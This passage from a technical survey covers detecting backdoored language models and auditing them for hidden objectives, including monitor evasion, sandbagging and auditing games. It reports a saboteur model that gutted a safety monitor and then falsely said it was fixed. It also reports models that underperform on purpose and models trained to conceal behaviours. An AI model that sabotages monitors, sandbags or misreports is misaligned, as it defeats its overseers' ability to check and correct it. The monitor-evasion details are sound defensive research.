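The same monitor wrongly blocked between 12.5% and 15.7% of clean prompts on average, although Min and colleagues had set its threshold to block 10%. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, a 15% rate would produce about 1,500 false alarms for every triggered prompt.

Many alarms may be unrelated to a backdoor. Min and colleagues also ran the monitor on models without a backdoor, using harmful requests with no jailbreak technique. It flagged 27% of these requests on Llama 3 8B and 92% on Qwen2.5-14B. An operator may well want to see such requests, but a flag means only that the prompt was unlike the 200 clean examples.

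A detector's measured performance can therefore depend heavily on the test traffic. Zhong and Raghunathan tested an existing detector, BEAT, on five backdoored models. With a threshold that flagged 2% of ordinary traffic, it caught between 0.3% and 32% of triggered prompts. They explain that BEAT's original evaluation measured false alarms on 100 short prompts, while theirs used varied conversations that included jailbreaks.

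A monitor that uses the strongest directions of the weight change flagged 93% to 100% of triggered runs in eight of nine setups, with false-positive rates below 1%. In the ninth it flagged only 67%, probably because the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI" also occurred in the ordinary traffic. The monitor widens the range it treats as normal after each alarm, so a second use of the same trigger might pass unless the operator keeps flagged inputs out of that range.

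A larger trusted set would reduce false alarms, but it is more likely to contain a trigger. When Keenan and colleagues tested an image classifier with the trigger in 5% of the trusted examples, the AUROC of attribution fell from 0.984 to 0.931. They did not repeat the test on language models.

### Comparing the answer with a clean model's predictions

Some services already run a small draft model that proposes tokens for the main model to accept or reject, which speeds up generation. Wen, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuard*, use the share of accepted tokens as an alarm. If the draft gives each possible token $t$ the probability $q(t)$ and the main model gives it $p(t)$, the chance of acceptance is

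$$\alpha = \sum_t \min\{p(t), q(t)\}.$$

Suppose the draft model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.8 and "I" a probability of 0.2. If the main model gives them 0.7 and 0.3, the chance of acceptance is 0.9. If a trigger changes the main model's probabilities to 0.01 and 0.99, the chance of acceptance falls to 0.21.

This signal comes from the model's behavior, not its internals, and requires no extra model computation where a service already uses a draft. On four backdoors in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the AUROC was between 0.929 and 0.974. Catching 95% of triggered prompts meant flagging 3.3% to 9.7% of clean ones. The method also detected subtly insecure code, with an AUROC of 0.927, but its AUROC was only 0.572 on a backdoor that promotes a brand in fluent, relevant answers.

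The normal acceptance rate ranges from about 0.68 for summaries to 0.83 for mathematics, so a threshold set on one kind of request may fail on another. An attacker can also weaken detection by adding harmless text after the payload. Adding 200 tokens lowered the AUROC for the whole answer from 0.97 to 0.54, but the AUROC for the first eight tokens alone was still 0.89.

When Wen and colleagues trained a backdoor to stay close to the draft's predictions, it still worked 92% of the time, and the monitor's AUROC fell to 0.557. This suggests that an attacker can hide from the monitor without weakening the backdoor, although they conclude the opposite.

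### Triggers that use ordinary circuits

Lasnier and colleagues warn that looking for unusual activations could miss backdoors from pretraining if they work through a model's normal components, as Gaperon's do through its ordinary language heads, but they did not test a detector. A Mahalanobis detector might still work in the middle layers of Gaperon-8B, where the trigger's signal differs from that of ordinary French, if the trigger's signal is large enough.

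Attribution could have the same blind spot, because it assumes that the backdoor and normal behavior rely on different weights. If the trusted examples include ordinary French, altering the language heads should change the loss on both those examples and the triggered answers. This would raise the correlation and make the trigger harder to detect. Without French in the trusted set, the monitor might flag every French answer, including ones that users asked for.

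A clean draft model would avoid part of this problem because it would predict that an English text continues in English, whichever attention heads the main model used to switch languages. The two models' predictions might differ only briefly, though, because after a few words of French the draft model would probably start to predict French too.

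## Auditing a model whose hidden objective is unknown

Auditors who search for a trigger assume that the model has one, but a model that promotes a hidden aim in every conversation does not. An auditor who receives an unfamiliar model may not know whether it has a trigger, a payload or an aim. To measure how well auditors do in this position, researchers run blind audits, also called auditing games, in which one team plants a flaw in a model and another team looks for it without knowing what it is.

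### The search for a planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) had four teams investigate the Claude model that exploits supposed biases of reward models. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Between them they used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to get around the concealment, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective. This suggests that access matters, but only one team lacked the weights and data. Because the successful teams had both, the result also can't show which they needed.

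Human teams can't repeat the game once they know the answer, so researchers later gave it to AI agents. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent working alone found the objective 13% of the time, and often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. The researchers had used this game while developing the agents, which may have inflated both figures.

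Interpretability tools and data search were both key to winning the auditing game, but their contributions are hard to separate. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that auditing agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents that had taught the model about the biases. The SAE may have helped mainly by leading the agents to those documents, which an outside auditor wouldn't have.

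Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried a tool that doesn't need those documents. One copy of the model turns an activation into a short description, a second copy turns the description back into an activation, and training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. Using it, agents could find the objective without access to the training data, and the descriptions sometimes mentioned the fictitious University of Oxford study from the invented documents. An SAE trained on the same generic text did not reliably help.

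The descriptions can contain false details. The researchers placed the tool at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. At a later layer, the descriptions no longer mentioned reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

More data did not always help. Agents that could search only the pretraining text, which contained the invented documents, did better than agents that could search all the training data. The agents with all the data expected the problem to come from later training and mostly searched there.

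### A game with benign models

The Marks audit had no benign models, so it couldn't measure false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) included three benign models among its five. The other two underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The team that built the models could also give them odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

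The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, vary prompts and apply deception probes. They classified only one of the five models correctly, wrongly flagging all three benign models and missing one that underperformed. They then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models on up to 16 correct demonstrations per test. They caught the model they had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly, the same score as flagging every model and one fewer than flagging none.

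The probes gave useful evidence about one of the underperforming models, but they also responded to harmless habits. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the full performance of both underperforming models. But it sometimes improved the benign models too, so it is easier for an auditor to recover a hidden ability than to prove that the model was hiding it.

### Anthropic's test with overt saboteurs

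In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested a lighter version of Anthropic's pre-release model audit in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and included two benign versions for comparison. The saboteurs mostly behaved normally on other tasks, so work for Anthropic acted as a kind of trigger.

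An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. A human researcher then had two hours to judge the five models from the results, and classified all five correctly. The researcher put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. In one transcript, a saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. The model made the monitor's detection functions return empty lists, then reported that the monitor was fixed.

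The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The researcher found clear evidence against the other two by reading the individual transcripts with the highest scores for worrying or bizarre behavior. Averages generally hide evidence of a rare trigger, because ten bad transcripts among 2,000 hardly change them.

The main limitation of this test is that the saboteurs did not try to hide their sabotage. It also spread to some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which made it easier to find, but the benign models misbehaved more than released versions of Claude do, which made the saboteurs harder to identify. The result is good evidence that the audit can catch open sabotage in situations that its instructions cover. It provides little evidence about whether the audit can catch a model that waits for a secret phrase, since none of the 700 instructions is likely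 to contain that phrase.

### Whether internal tools add anything

Treutlein and colleagues' auditor worked from transcripts, without looking at activations. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested what tools for inspecting a model's internals add. They trained each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviors and not to confess to it. An AI agent investigated each model with various tools, then made ten guesses about the hidden behavior. It succeeded if any guess was right, which is a generous rule because a real auditor would still have to find out which one was right.

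| Tools in the AuditBench tests | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation and text completion | 58.0% |
| Conversation and user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
| Conversation and answers with a prewritten opening | 51.6% |
| Conversation and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three successful tools use only the model's outputs. A second AI model wrote many varied prompts for each tool. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the tools did no better than conversation.

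Internal tools helped on the easiest models, which had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had weaker training against confession. Five internal tools averaged a 46.9% success rate on these models, compared with 40.2% for conversation alone. On models with stronger training against confession, the tools lowered the success rate by almost four percentage points.

One of the 14 behaviors closely resembles a sleeper agent's. The model gives only positive feedback to users who work at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. None of the internal tools helped to find this behavior. When the agent had the model write user messages, it found the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the version, because the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. Microsoft's scanner gets its candidate triggers in much the same way.

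Some of the failures happened because the agent didn't use what its tools found. When it audited a model that cheats on programming tests, the SAE showed features for competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, which is well behind current models, so a stronger one might get more from the same tools.

An internal tool can also seem useful only because nobody asked the model the right question. To control for this, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. In one scenario, the model decides whether to violate a safety policy based on conditions such as whether logging is off. Some models learned to explain their real rule, some learned to give a false one, and some learned no explanation. An AI auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict others,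 with these accuracies:

| Auditor's information in the Pando tests | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Decisions and the model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Decisions and relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Decisions and SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |

Relevance patching uses gradients to estimate how much each part of the input affects the decision. The accuracies understate its usefulness, because it often identified the right conditions even when the auditor got the exact thresholds wrong. Knowing that a model's behavior depends on logging, for example, is important in itself. For models without explanations, relevance patching raised the F1 score for naming the conditions from 61.6% to 78.4%.

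Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that many of the Pando models had lost some of their conversational ability. They retrained 80 of them with a gentler method. The logit lens, which reads an intermediate activation as if it were the model's final prediction, improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. Its poor results in the original study may be partly due to the models' lost abilities.

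Wang and colleagues also audited 163 models with planted medical biases, such as giving Asian patients lower doses. All three internal tools they tried helped find the racial bias, but steering towards honesty made the age bias harder to find. Conversation worked best on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning. So a tool's performance on one planted flaw is a poor predictor of its performance on another.

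### An order for the checks

These results favor starting with checks that need little access and assume little about the flaw. One reasonable order is:

| Check | Access | What counts as a lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Converse widely, and have the model complete texts and write user messages | Queries, with control over the prompt's format | Misbehavior in even one transcript, or an odd detail that recurs |
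| 2. Search the training data | The data | Examples or documents that could teach a hidden behavior |
| 3. Scan for memorized triggers | Weights | A string that changes the model's answers |
| 4. Compare the model with a clean relative | Weights of both models | Topics or words on which they differ most |
| 5. Apply probes, SAEs or written descriptions of activations | Activations, and often a tool trained for this model | A signal on suspicious prompts but not on matched ones |
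| 6. Train a copy on a few correct answers | Permission to train, and the answers | A large jump in performance |

An auditor who can only query the model can run only the first check. Auditors with more access should repeat the first check whenever a later one suggests a new topic or phrase to try.

Auditors need to confirm any lead they find. If the lead is a possible trigger, the payload should appear on new prompts that contain it and not on matched prompts without it. The same string should have no such effect on a clean model. If the lead is an internal feature, suppressing it should reduce the payload more than suppressing random features does. Even a confirmed payload may be only a learned response to the trigger, rather than a sign that the model has a hidden objective.

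*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes two models, each with three planted objectives, including one to promote a fictional dessert brand. Suppressing the features the researchers had found reduced the behavior from 100% of the test prompts to none. But this worked only if the suppression continued while the model wrote its answer, so the features may represent the dessert as a topic rather than an objective to promote it.

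Confessions also call for caution, because models steered towards honesty in AuditBench often admitted to faults they did not have, which led the auditing agent to pursue false leads. Harmful actions need less support from evidence about the model's internals, since a model that disables a safety monitor has misbehaved whether or not anyone can find the feature responsible.

A negative result is useful only if the record shows what the auditor could have found. The record should list the model version, the auditor's level of access, the prompts and tools, the alarm thresholds and the time spent. It should also give each tool's detection rate on models with known flaws, preferably planted in copies of the model under audit. "The scanner found no working trigger, and it finds one in 36 of 41 models with a fixed-phrase backdoor" is a better entry than "no backdoor". A trainer who knows which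 detector will be used can sometimes train the model to evade it, so the record should also state whether the trainer could have known the auditor's tools.

### What a clean scan is worth

Suppose an auditor believes that 1% of models like the one under audit have a backdoor. Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of 41 sleeper agents with a fixed-phrase payload, so it missed 5/41, or 12.2%. If $\pi$ is the prior probability of a backdoor, $s$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-positive rate, the probability of a backdoor after a clean scan is

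$$P(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s) + (1-\pi)(1-f)}.$$

Suppose 1% of models have a backdoor, and a scanner misses 12.2% of them but never flags a clean model. A model that passes the scan then has a probability of 0.01 × 0.122 / (0.01 × 0.122 + 0.99), or about 0.12%, of having a backdoor. Among 100,000 models, 1,000 would have a backdoor, and the scanner would pass about 122 of them along with the 99,000 clean ones.

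This calculation holds only for backdoors like those tested, and all 41 models had the same trigger and payload. If the scanner catches only 20% of unfamiliar backdoors, a clean scan lowers the probability of a backdoor from 1% to 0.8%. If the auditor thinks a backdoor is equally likely to be familiar or unfamiliar, the average detection rate is about 54%, and a clean scan lowers the probability to 0.46%. For a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, the probability would stay at 1%.

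A detector's detection rate could drop sharply on a new set of models. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two published detectors on their own sleeper agents, both did worse than their original papers had reported. One of them, ICLScan, caught none of the six backdoored versions of one model and two-thirds of those of another, even though the researchers gave it the exact payload.

A scanner's false-positive rate, $f$, matters a great deal when interpreting an alarm but has little effect on the meaning of a clean scan. The chance of no false alarms on $N$ clean models is $(1-f)^N$. If a test produces no false alarms, setting this chance to 5% gives an upper bound on $f$ of roughly $3/N$, with 95% confidence. For the 13 clean models in Microsoft's test, this approximation gives about 23%, and the exact bound is 21%.

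At that false-alarm rate, a clean scan would still lower the probability of a backdoor to about 0.16%, but only about 4% of alarms would be real. The researchers would need to scan about 340 clean models without a false alarm to be confident that an alarm is more likely to be real than false. The scanner also produces a string that the auditor can test, so the auditor doesn't have to rely on the alarm alone.

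Several clean scans may be weaker evidence than they seem, because scanners can miss the same backdoors. Suppose two scanners each catch 20% of unfamiliar backdoors, and a clean result from the first lowers the probability of a backdoor to 0.8%. A clean result from the second would lower it to 0.64% if their misses were independent, but would leave it at 0.8% if both miss the same backdoors. Scanners that all look for a fixed string probably share many of their misses, so the second check should be of a different kind, such as a comparison with a clean related model.
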